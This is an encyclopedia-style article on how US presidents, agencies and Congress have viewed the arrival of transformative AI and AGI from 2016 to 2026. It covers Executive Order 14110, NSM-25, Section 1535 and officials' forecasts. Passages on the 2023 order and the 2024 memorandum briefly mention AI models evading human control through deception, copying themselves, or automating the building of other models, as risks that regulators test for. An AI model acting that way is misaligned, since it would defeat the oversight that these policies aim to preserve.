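# United States government expectations about the arrival of transformative AI

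## What counts as a government expectation

United States government expectations about transformative AI are the beliefs that presidents, agencies and lawmakers have held, and signaled to others, about when artificial intelligence will become powerful enough to remake the economy or the balance of power between states. In 2016 an official report put general AI decades away. Ten years later, presidential directives, defense law and chip export rules all bear on the question. Few of these texts contain a date, and they differ on what would arrive.

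### The vocabulary

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy or the balance of power about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, so it is defined by its abilities rather than its effects. *Transformative AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this vocabulary took shape, makes the same distinction. It matters in practice because an AGI would change very little if nobody deployed it, while a narrower system could have large effects. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field, though since autumn 2026 President Trump has also used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

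Official texts differ widely in what they count as AGI. A Senate bill, S. 2604, required only the "potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" (text from the legislative tracker Bill Sponsor). The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, used a much stricter definition, quoted by The Washington Times (2024), of systems at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains" that would also "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". Section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which created a Pentagon committee on advanced AI, names AGI four times but does not define it in its list of terms (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI law). DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee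 on artificial general intelligence* (2025) relied on a definition from IBM to explain the provision.

Two officials could both tell a hearing that AGI will arrive by 2030 and be predicting very different systems. One, following the Senate bill, might mean software that can do most of what a competent office worker does. The other, following the commission's wording, might mean a system that outdoes the best chemist at chemistry and the best general at strategy. The second official may well think that the first one's AGI already exists.

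A *timeline* is an estimate of when a given level of AI will arrive, and it depends heavily on how that level is described. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field for the think tank RAND, cites a 2023 poll of AI researchers. Their median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but their median date for the full automation of labor was 2116. The answers differ by 69 years, although a casual reader might take the two questions to be the same.

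Forecasters of transformative AI have different events in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; it is deployed in widely used products; and it begins to measurably change productivity, labor markets or national security. Computer scientists tend to forecast the first and economists the third. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. An official's date is hard to use until it is clear which event the official meant.

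*Takeoff* is the period in which AI moves from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last, with slow ones taking decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. The researcher Paul Christiano classified them by economic growth, and called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Even that slow takeoff would be faster than any growth on record. A fast takeoff might come from *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, with less and less human direction. AI systems already help to write code and design experiments at the companies that build them, but the term refers to the stage at which they do nearly all of that work and each generation speeds up the next.

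### Three separate beliefs

Official writing on advanced AI tends to conflate beliefs about when AGI will arrive, how fast progress will be afterwards, and how much it matters who builds it first, although none of these beliefs follows from the others.

A short timeline does not imply a fast takeoff. Sarma and colleagues describe some forecasters who expect AGI soon but gradual progress afterwards, and others who think a decade or more could pass between AI that automates its own research and superintelligence, because hardware, data or theory would slow it down. A fast takeoff also does not imply rapid change outside the laboratory. Capabilities could advance quickly within a company while the wider economy changed little and the government saw little of this.

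Officials most readily express beliefs about which country will build AGI first, but these beliefs reveal the least about when they expect it to arrive. Someone who thinks the first country to build AGI will dominate the century has good reason to want a crash program now, even if AGI is twenty years off, while someone who expects it in two years may see little point in one if they think rivals would copy it within months. There is also a serious case that being first matters less than Washington tends to assume. Sarma and colleagues cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that in past technological revolutions power shifted toward the countries that spread a technology through their economies, whether or not they had invented it. An official persuaded by Ding could expect AGI very soon and still put the money into adoption.

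So when a document urges haste, the haste may come from any of the three. The text alone often does not settle which.

### Who speaks for the United States

The president speaks with the most authority and can direct the executive branch. White House advisers draft policy and explain it to the press, but their authority comes from the president, and their personal forecasts are not binding on anyone. Departments such as Defense and Commerce write strategies and rules within their own fields. The intelligence agencies assess what other countries can do and intend to do, mostly in secret, and do not set policy. Congress speaks as a body only when it legislates, so a single senator's warning about superintelligence represents only that senator's view. Commissions such as the USCC give advice. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, counted 32 recommendations in the commission's 2024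 report, all addressed to Congress, which did not have to adopt any of them.

The documents these bodies produce differ in legal weight.

| Document | Source of its force | Who can undo it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president's constitutional powers, or powers that Congress has delegated | Any sitting president; Congress too, where the power was its own to delegate | Usually the full text, in the Federal Register |
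| National security memorandum | The same | The same | Sometimes the text, sometimes nothing for decades |
| Statute | A vote of both houses plus the president's signature, or a vote to override a veto | Congress, by a new statute; a court, if the law is unconstitutional | The full text |
| Commission recommendation | None | Not applicable | Usually the full text |

The first two rows differ less than their names suggest. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff, cites a Justice Department opinion that a presidential directive's legal effect depends on its substance, not its label. The larger difference is secrecy. *Presidential Directives* (2019), also from the Congressional Research Service, reports that many national security directives are classified and may stay classified for years or decades after the administration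 that issued them leaves office. The public record of what presidents have ordered on AI could therefore be missing important documents.

A president can also easily cancel a predecessor's directives, but they remain in force until someone cancels or replaces them. President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI of October 2024, known as NSM-25, remained in force for more than sixteen months of President Trump's second term before a new memorandum replaced it. That does not mean the Trump administration agreed with it.

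Congress can write an executive order's terms into law, so that the next president cannot undo them with another order. It can also revoke the order or deny it money. Congress seldom revokes an order, because a president who disagrees can veto the attempt. Richards cites a study suggesting that Congress has modified fewer than 4 percent of executive orders. Congress cannot override some presidential powers at all. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law on how passports should describe Jerusalem, because the Constitution gives the president alone the power to recognize foreign sovereigns.

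According to Richards, the White House budget office circulates a draft of an executive order and interested agencies argue over its exact wording, often through three rounds of comment. The president is not usually involved directly at that stage. A sentence about AGI that remains in the final order is therefore good evidence of what several agencies were willing to accept, but weaker evidence of what the president thinks.

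### Ranking the evidence by its cost

What a speaker stands to lose is a better guide to sincerity than legal force, since a binding order can still be boilerplate. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has applied to AI the concept of a "costly signal" from international relations, meaning a statement or action that the sender cannot back down from without losing political standing, reputation or money. The loss can come at the outset, as with a large investment in testing facilities, or later, as when the sender breaks a public promise. CSET had in mind governments trying to read each other's intentions, but the same test works, imperfectly, for judging what a government believes.

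Remarks that officials make while in office are the weakest evidence of what the government expects. An official who predicts AGI within three years faces almost no consequences for being wrong, and will often have left the job before anyone can check. Officials also speak to influence audiences such as Congress, allies or the Chinese government.

Remarks that officials make after leaving office are a little better as evidence. A former official no longer has to defend the administration's line, has some personal credibility at risk, and may describe what colleagues privately believed. But former officials also take jobs, advise companies and sell books, which can bias what they say, and hindsight can distort their memories. Their remarks are evidence about the officials involved at the time, but don't commit the present government to anything.

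Published strategies rank higher because several agencies have to agree on them and critics can quote them back to the government. But agencies can set a goal in a strategy without funding it.

Statutes with deadlines take more effort, since someone has to assemble the votes and a named official then has to do what the statute requires, though how much more varies by statute. Section 1535 required the Pentagon to set up its committee by April 1, 2026 and to report to Congress by January 31, 2027. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold 2026), a commentary from the legal research group LawAI, points out that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget, and that such bodies sometimes serve more as a signal than as a way to get work done. It reports no public sign that the committee existed as of June 30, 2026. The parent law is similarly limited, since it authorizes military spending levels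 but appropriates no money (Goss, *The FY26 National Defense Authorization Act*).

Laws of this kind are also uncertain evidence of what Congress expects, because legislators can plan for something without predicting it. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to a war over Taiwan, which defense planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. A legislator could vote for an AGI committee while thinking AGI is unlikely before 2050. The deadlines in Section 1535 show when Congress wanted an answer, but not what answer it expected.

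Rules and budgets that involve a sacrifice rank highest as evidence of what a government expects. When the government bars American companies from selling advanced chips to China, those companies lose revenue and the government loses some goodwill. Money spent on AI is also unavailable to other programs. One can try to infer the government's beliefs about timing from such choices, and a belief inferred from actions in this way is called an *implied expectation*.

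A government's actions, even those that require a serious commitment, are weaker evidence of when it expects AGI than they look. Sarma and colleagues discuss a similar inference in business, where analysts treat the hundreds of billions of dollars that technology companies spend on data centers as a forecast of AGI. They warn that a company may spend heavily without thinking AGI is near, because falling behind would be ruinous if it were. Governments are open to the same pressure. They may also have other motives, since an official who thought AGI was decades away could support chip controls to slow China's military or to protect an industry. A serious commitment shows that a government means something by what it does, but not which of its beliefs led it to act. This makes timelines hard to study, because the evidence that required the least commitment is often the only kind that includes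 a year.

### Words that carry no date

The word "race" can lead readers to infer a timeline where none is given. It implies a rival and a goal, but not a date for reaching the goal. The USCC recommended a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI without giving a year. President Trump's executive order of January 2025, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", also without specifying a year or a level of capability. The order took its definition of AI from existing law. That definition, set out in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set, which includes spam filters.

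The United States and China may not be pursuing the same goal in AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarizes a September 2025 forum in the Capitol where panelists warned against picturing competition with China as a simple race to AGI. They argued that American companies often stress breakthroughs at the frontier, while China's "AI Plus" strategy puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries.

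"Transformative" has a different problem, which is that its strict sense is far from its everyday one. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy adopted the strict sense, a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution, in 2016. It later admitted that most people who encountered its definition misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" had made the comparison sound routine. Even specialists find the strict sense unclear. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls it "far from obvious" what such a change would amount to. A cabinet secretary who calls AI transformative may mean that it will end most human work, or that it will matter about as much as the smartphone. Neither meaning specifies when the change will happen. Electricity was transformative by any standard, but Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that the productivity gains in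 American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it.

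## From "decades away" to a live question, 2016 to mid-2024

The record begins in October 2016, near the end of the Obama administration, when the White House released the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a survey of AI and the policy problems it raised. The council coordinates science policy across the executive branch. In the cover letter, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed humans' broad intelligence "in the next 20 years", or before late 2036.

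### The 2016 forecast

The main text repeated the forecast without the number. It defined general AI, or AGI, as a "notional future" system whose behavior appears at least as intelligent as a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks. It said the consensus of private-sector experts was that such a system "will not be achieved for at least decades", and that the council's Committee on Technology agreed. The government presented no analysis of its own to support the forecast.

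Those experts disagreed more than the word "consensus" suggests. In a footnote, the National Science and Technology Council said expert opinion ranged from 2030 to centuries away. It also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040. Someone who gives even odds for 2040 would not normally call it "very unlikely" by 2036, so the cover letter expressed more confidence than the survey supported.

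The council had reason to discount early dates because AI researchers had a long history of optimism. In 1957, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took forty years. A review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 found that most forecasters expected general AI within about 20 years of when they were writing. But the council also cited a study of technology forecasts in general, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin flip. That finding undermines confident predictions that general AI is far away as much as confident predictions that it is close.

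The council concluded from this that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified, namely work on existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund research on longer-term ones. This argument depends on a long timeline, because the policies for the two cases coincide only while there is plenty of time. An official who expected AGI in five years might want to oversee the largest training projects right away instead of relying on work on existing problems such as privacy.

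Expectations about the economy were also modest. The council noted that many people compared the promise of AI to the "transformative impacts" of mobile computing, a much smaller change than the Industrial Revolution. It expected the main short-term effect to be the automation of some tasks, with the heaviest losses in lower-wage jobs. In July of that year, Jason Furman, chair of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, had said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it.

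What the council proposed instead of early action was a watch for warning signs. It had asked researchers which milestones might show that general AI was approaching, and they gave three kinds of answer:

- One system handles a broad range of loosely structured tasks. The example was a robot as good as a person at all routine housecleaning.
- One method does work that previously took several different methods.
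- Researchers solve a specific technical problem, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to others. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

The council recommended that a subcommittee track such milestones and report on them to senior officials, that the government watch for them in other countries, and that companies tell the government when they expected to reach one. It also warned that progress would become harder to monitor if competition made commercial laboratories, which regularly published their research in 2016, more secretive.

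By 2023 a single chatbot could translate between dozens of languages and write a passable poem in Russian, but no robot could clean a house as well as a person. An official using the list would have found two of the three signs largely present and the third missing, and would have had no guidance on how to respond.

### The 2021 commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commissioners unanimously approved their final report and submitted it on March 1, 2021, according to the press release in Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021).

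The NSCAI commissioners paid very little attention to general AI. In their background chapter, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, they wrote that "forecasting the future of AI is difficult", noting that five years earlier few people would have predicted systems that could write text almost indistinguishable from human prose. They saw no slowdown coming, but they thought the AI of the day had "narrow and deep competencies" that differed fundamentally from human ones.

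In its January 2021 draft, NSCAI was more specific about timing, writing that breakthroughs toward general AI were "decades away and in no way guaranteed". The draft cited no survey or forecast, and the only footnote in that paragraph pointed to two online articles listing companies working on AGI. The 2016 council had named the experts it was relying on. Because it was a draft, it is better evidence of what the commission's members and staff thought in January than of what they formally approved in March. They still expected general AI, if anyone achieved it, to have an "enormous impact" on the economy, society and security, and they wanted the United States to keep working toward it.

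The commission's most urgent concerns were China and AI that already existed. The draft described the Chinese state as training engineers, backing "national champion" companies and acquiring foreign technology, partly by espionage. It cited a Defense Department estimate that only 8 percent of the world's semiconductor fabrication would be in the United States by 2022, down from 40 percent in the 1990s. Commissioners warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. They wanted the defense and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready by 2025" and, VentureBeat reported, the intelligence agencies to fully automate many tasks by 2030.

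Both deadlines were for government offices to adopt the technology, not predictions of what AI would be able to do. The commissioners believed that "whoever translates AI developments into applications first will have the advantage", a view close to Jeffrey Ding's argument that the spread of a technology matters more than its invention. Someone who holds this view can think AGI is decades away and still be in a great hurry, as was apparently true of the commissioners.

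### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Specialists already knew the methods behind the chatbot, but it gave the public, including members of Congress and their staff, a system that could attempt almost any written task. Officials who had thought of AI as a set of tools for separate jobs now had to consider what a more capable version of one general tool might do.

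The White House's first major response was a set of voluntary promises from seven companies in July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to test new models for dangerous capabilities before release, share information about risks, and protect their models from theft. The promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than any then on the market. Because this standard was based on models already released, the White House did not have to predict how powerful future models would be or when they would arrive.

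Two Democratic senators, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, led the Senate's effort to consult outside experts on AI. In the summer of 2023 they organized three briefings for their colleagues, the last of which was the first classified briefing for all senators devoted solely to AI. In the fall they held nine "AI Insight Forums" with more than 150 participants. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the participants, who included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk, union presidents, civil rights leaders and academic critics of the industry.

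The senators moderated the forums, which were closed to the press and the public, and wanted experts to challenge one another candidly. Schumer announced the eighth forum, held on December 6, 2023, as a session on risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios". When the senators published their list of forums five months later, they called it "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", though their introduction still mentioned "the threat of potential doomsday scenarios" as one reason they had formed the group.

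The closed format limits what one can conclude from the session. The public can read the participants' written statements, but any estimate of when AGI will arrive, or how likely it is to end in disaster, is only the view of the participant who gave it. The Senate majority leader held an official session on the subject, which was a clear change from 2016, when the White House had associated such fears with science fiction. The session shows that senior lawmakers thought the possibility worth discussing, but they did not state on the record how probable they thought it was or how soon they expected it.

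### A threshold in place of a forecast

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on October 30, between the first two Senate forums and the rest. He wrote that his administration placed "the highest urgency" on governing AI, partly because of the "rapid speed" at which its capabilities were advancing. This is a belief about the pace of progress, not about where it would lead or by when. The order's list of 33 definitions does not include AGI.

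The order concentrated on what it called *dual-use foundation models*. These are large models, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It gave three examples of such tasks:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
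- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, against a wide range of targets;
- evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

None of these requires AGI. A model could greatly help someone build a biological weapon and still be unable to run a small business. But the third example would have looked out of place in government policy seven years earlier.

It is hard to know whether a model fits this definition until it exists, and the government wanted to hear about such models while companies were still training them. So the order set an interim test based on compute. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defense, to have the Commerce Department require reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). Companies had to report their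 training plans, how they protected the training process and the finished model from theft, and the results of any safety testing. Until the government published its own testing guidance, those results had to cover biological weapons, software attacks and the possibility that the model could copy itself.

A second threshold applied to hardware. Anyone who acquired a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in one data center with fast enough connections, had to report its existence, location and total computing power. At maximum speed, a cluster of exactly that size would perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold for models, in a little under twelve days. Real clusters fall well short of their maximum, and at 40 percent of it the same run would take about 29 days. The government would therefore learn of a machine that could produce a reportable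 model in about a month, even if its owner had announced no plan to train one.

Companies must report any training run that exceeds 10^26 operations, whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. They can estimate the total before the run starts from the number of chips, their speed and how long they plan to use them. Officials don't have to predict when AGI will arrive, or even agree that it will. Someone who expected it in three years and someone who expected it in fifty could both support the rule, because few companies would have to report if progress stalled, and reports would come early if it accelerated. In 2016 the council had only recommended that companies tell the government about approaching milestones. The 2023 order made reporting compulsory and replaced the milestones with a computing threshold.

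The order's threshold rests on the assumption that compute is a reasonable guide to what a model can do. The drafters evidently knew that this holds only roughly, since they set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as researchers learn to get the same performance from less compute, because a dangerous model might then never reach it. To address this, the order required the Commerce Department to set its own technical conditions and update them regularly.

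The order is good evidence that the Biden administration took the next generation or two of AI models seriously, but it does not establish that anyone in the White House expected AGI by a particular year. No publicly known model had used 10^26 operations of compute when Biden signed the order, so the drafters presumably thought that larger models, and possibly more dangerous ones, were coming fairly soon. The order also gave the Energy Department 270 days to plan testing tools that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems could do. But an official who saw only a small chance of a dangerous model in the next few years might well have picked the same threshold, since a reporting requirement imposes little burden.

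President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order had already led to NSM-25, the national security memorandum it called for.

### The Senate asks for a definition

Outside experts working under government contract were more willing to warn of severe risks. In a government-commissioned report that TIME described in March 2024, they warned that advanced AI and AGI could destabilize global security "in ways reminiscent of the introduction of nuclear weapons" (the wording comes from a summary by OODA Loop). In the worst case, they wrote, AI could threaten human extinction. Commissioning the report did not commit the government to its conclusions, and they did not become policy.

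The four senators published their own conclusions on May 15, 2024, in a 31-page roadmap (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). Its main spending target was at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI. The senators took that figure from the NSCAI, whose draft had put general AI decades away. The roadmap mentions AGI in its national security section.

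The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group recognized a "significant level of uncertainty" about whether general-purpose AI systems would reach AGI. The senators noted that experts disagreed about what the term meant and what threshold would count as having achieved it. They therefore asked the relevant committees to define AGI better with the help of experts, estimate how likely its development was and how large its risks would be, and base a policy framework on the answers. They did not offer a date or ask for one, so a committee could have estimated the likelihood without saying whether it meant by 2030 or by 2100.

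In another passage the senators acknowledged that the intelligence agencies were already monitoring adversaries' work on emerging technology and AI, "including artificial general intelligence", and asked for legislation to ensure that this "long-term monitoring" continued. Congress had not defined the term, and the roadmap did not disclose any working definition the agencies used or any estimate they had made of China's progress.

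Elsewhere the senators planned for very powerful systems without saying when they expected them. They asked committees to work out when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, and suggested the Energy Department's rules for nuclear weapons information as a model. They also wanted a way to decide "when, or if" to put export controls on powerful AI systems themselves.

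The roadmap was nonbinding advice from four senators to their colleagues, and its passage on AGI did not name a committee or set a deadline for an answer.

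## The 2024 National Security Memorandum and claims of AGI within a presidential term

President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on October 24, 2024, twelve days before the election that returned Donald Trump to office. His 2023 executive order had called for the memorandum, which ran to nearly 40 pages plus a classified annex. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes it as by far the most comprehensive statement of American policy on AI and national security up to that point. The memorandum focuses on frontier models and largely passes over the AI of the previous decade, such as face recognition.

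Officials told CSIS that strategy papers from the early nuclear and space eras had directly inspired the memorandum. CSIS gives the example of NSC-68, the 1950 paper that recommended a massive arms buildup against the Soviet Union. NSC-68 predicted that the Soviet Union would have enough atomic bombs by 1954 to do grave damage in a surprise attack, but Biden's memorandum gives no comparable date.

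### Four drivers and no date

The nearest thing to a forecast is section 1(e) of Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Biden wrote there that predicting technological change with certainty is impossible, but that the drivers behind recent AI progress "show little sign of abating". He named four of them:

- algorithmic improvements that build on one another;
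- more efficient computing hardware;
- companies' growing willingness to invest heavily in research and development;
- larger sets of training data.

Several of these drivers multiply each other's effects. Suppose better algorithms halve the arithmetic a model needs, new chips do twice as much arithmetic per dollar, and a company doubles its budget. The company can now train a model as if it had eight times its old compute. After three such rounds, the factor is 512. Someone who expects a round every year or two has good reason to expect very different systems by 2030. But Biden did not say how much ability each round adds, or how much more ability AGI would require. Not every driver can continue forever, because budgets and the supply of human writing are limited.

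Biden concluded that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose". The memorandum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose system near the best performance of its day on public benchmarks or similar tests, but its list of definitions does not include AGI. Like the standard in the companies' 2023 promises, this threshold rises as the technology improves, so setting it required no predictions.

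Senior officials were just as cautious when they briefed reporters the evening before. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of AI* (2024), one of them described frontier AI as "poised to shape" military, intelligence and geopolitical competition, but gave no year. The official also said the classified annex mainly covers threats from adversaries. The annex could contain an estimate of when China might reach some level of capability, but the public cannot know.

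In 2016 the White House endorsed the view that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was at least decades away. In 2024 Biden did not repeat that view, but he also did not say that AGI was near.

### What the tasks and deadlines imply

Most of the memorandum consists of instructions to agencies, many with a deadline counted from October 24. These are some of the main ones.

| Deadline | Date it expired | Task |
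|---|---|---|
| 30 days | November 23, 2024 | The Defense Department and the intelligence director's office set up a group on how to buy AI |
| 45 days | December 8, 2024 | Agencies' chief AI officers form a coordination group |
| 90 days | January 22, 2025 | White House and intelligence staff review whether spying priorities cover threats to the American AI industry |
| 120 days | February 21, 2025 | The National Security Agency develops classified tests of models' ability to assist cyberattacks |
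| 180 days | April 22, 2025 | The AI Safety Institute pursues tests of at least two frontier models before their release |
| 270 days | July 21, 2025 | The institute sends the president its first report on test results |

The 90-day deadlines expired two days after Trump's inauguration, so most of the work fell to an administration that had not ordered it. The election was still undecided when the memorandum was issued in October, and a victory for Vice President Kamala Harris would have meant more continuity.

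Like the deadlines in Section 1535, the memorandum's deadlines show when the White House wanted the work done, not when it expected AGI. Biden also told agencies to report on their progress every year for at least five years after the first report, or until about 2030, so the White House evidently expected them to be doing similar work then.

Biden directed the AI Safety Institute, an office in the Commerce Department, to test whether models could help with cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, or carry out malicious behavior on their own. He also wanted tests of whether a model could automate the development of other models with such abilities, which would be a narrow form of recursive self-improvement. Because the testing program covered "current and near-future" systems, the administration must have thought it possible, if not necessarily likely, that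 a model would show some of this ability fairly soon.

Biden gave the Energy Department 30 days from receiving a frontier model to complete its first evaluation of the model's knowledge of nuclear and radiological weapons. The deadline suggests that his administration expected new models to come out so quickly that a slow review would be useless.

However, the testing program depended on companies volunteering and on an office with few resources. When a reporter on the White House call asked whether the administration would make such commitments binding, an official replied that it was still working with Congress on various proposals. Analysts at CSET counted eight tasks with deadlines for which the institute was fully or partly responsible, and warned that it lacked significant funding and staff. An administration sure that AGI would arrive within three years would presumably have tried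 harder to fund the tests, although only Congress could have provided most of the money.

Biden's instructions on protecting AI secrets focused on what he called "critical technical artifacts", chiefly model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Besides the review of spying priorities, intelligence officials had 180 days to list the most plausible ways for foreign actors to disrupt or compromise the AI supply chain. The committee that screens foreign investments was to consider whether a deal would expose training methods. According to CSIS, the reasoning was that spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on models makes little sense if China can steal them cheaply. Stolen weights lose value as better models appear, so this effort is most worthwhile to someone who thinks the current or next generation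 already matters for security, whether or not they believe in AGI.

The memorandum's instructions on computing facilities suggest the largest expectations for AI. Agencies that built or renovated these facilities had to consider whether large-scale AI could serve their missions. The White House chief of staff was to coordinate faster permits for data centers, power plants and transmission lines, but had no deadline. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, spoke at the National Defense University on the day the memorandum was released. He said that the United States would risk falling behind unless it added tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power within "the next few years" (*Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, 2024).

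CSIS compared this with the country's total generating capacity of about 1,250 gigawatts. An extra 300 gigawatts would add nearly a quarter, and the country had not built at such a pace for decades. Sullivan would not have asked for that if he had been confident that AI progress was about to stall. But the White House could not grant most of the money and permits he was asking for. CSIS read the word "coordinate" in the memorandum as a tacit admission that Congress, states and local governments held most of the necessary powers.

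### Sullivan's range of futures

In the same speech Sullivan called the speed of change in AI "breathtaking", and his main example came from biology. By 2018 scientists had worked out the structures of around 150,000 proteins, some after years of work with microscopes and x-rays. Google DeepMind then showed that AI could predict such structures, and by 2022 it had released predictions for hundreds of millions of proteins. Sullivan told his audience that an AI application their agencies were working on could look fundamentally different six weeks later.

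The protein example is good evidence that AI can transform a field within a few years, but weaker evidence about AGI, because the DeepMind system could do only one task.

Sullivan did not endorse any one forecast of AI progress. He had asked scientists, investors, company heads and civil society groups what to expect, and their answers varied widely. Some thought AI's abilities would continue to grow exponentially and build on themselves, perhaps "well within this decade". Others thought that progress had reached a plateau or soon would, and that applying existing systems would matter most for the foreseeable future. Sullivan considered it his job to prepare the government for the full range of possibilities in 2025, 2027, 2030 and beyond.

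The 2016 council thought the same near-term policies would work in either case. Sullivan thought the two views had "vastly different implications", so a sensible policy had to include some measures that would help only if one of them was right. NSM-25 fits that description fairly well. Its sections on procurement, hiring and shared computing would be useful even if AI never improved again, because agencies were slow to use what already existed. Its tests for models that can build other models matter mainly if progress continues.

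Sullivan made his firmest claims about adoption. He warned that the United States could have the best models and still lose its advantage if its rivals put theirs to use faster. This gave agencies a reason to adopt AI quickly, whenever transformative AI might arrive.

His tone became more urgent as he prepared to leave. At a White House briefing on January 13, 2025, a reporter asked him to name the greatest threat facing the next administration. The Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* reports that he named the "breathtaking speed" with which AI would transform the world, rather than China or Russia. Later that week he called the news site Axios to warn, in its summary, that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or the United States prevailed. He added that progress routinely exceeded projections. According to Axios's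 *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he also said that he was not "an AI doomer" and that he thought the country could manage the risks.

These statements are about pace and stakes. The next few years could be decisive because AGI will arrive in them, or because choices made in that time about chips, power and alliances will determine who leads twenty years later. Axios reported that in private, Biden's senior officials always came back to China and presented every move as a way to keep it from getting ahead. This suggests that rivalry with China was a large part of the urgency, whatever the officials thought about when AGI would arrive.

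Sullivan gave his clearest answer on timing in August 2025, when he was teaching at Harvard and the podcast host Nathan Labenz asked him how soon he expected powerful AI. He said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China* that transformative AI in the next couple of years was a "distinct possibility", that the government had to base policy on that possibility, and that he had taken it very seriously in office. He did not think it was inevitable, or certain by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because very smart people disagreed about how much still had to happen first.

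Sullivan called this a planning assumption, which an official could adopt whether they put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 20% or 80%. He also told Labenz that he had a hard time with abstractions such as recursive self-improvement leading to a country's worth of geniuses in a data center. He preferred to think about specific dangers, such as the use of AI in cyberattacks in 2025, so his sense of urgency did not depend on a fast takeoff.

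He still held this position in 2026. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that strategists should not bet on one future for AI. They asked whether progress would accelerate toward superintelligence or stay uneven, whether breakthroughs would be easy or hard to copy, and whether China was racing to the frontier or concentrating on spreading the technology. The two answers to each question combine into eight possible worlds, and progress accelerates toward superintelligence in half of them.

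### Buchanan's forecast

Ben Buchanan, Biden's former special adviser on AI, was much more definite. On March 4, 2025, six weeks after leaving office, he said on *The Ezra Klein Show*, a New York Times podcast, that he expected extraordinarily capable AI systems within a couple of years, "quite likely during Donald Trump's presidency" (Klein and Buchanan, 2025, *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*). Trump's term ends on January 20, 2029, so the outer limit of the forecast was a little under four years away.

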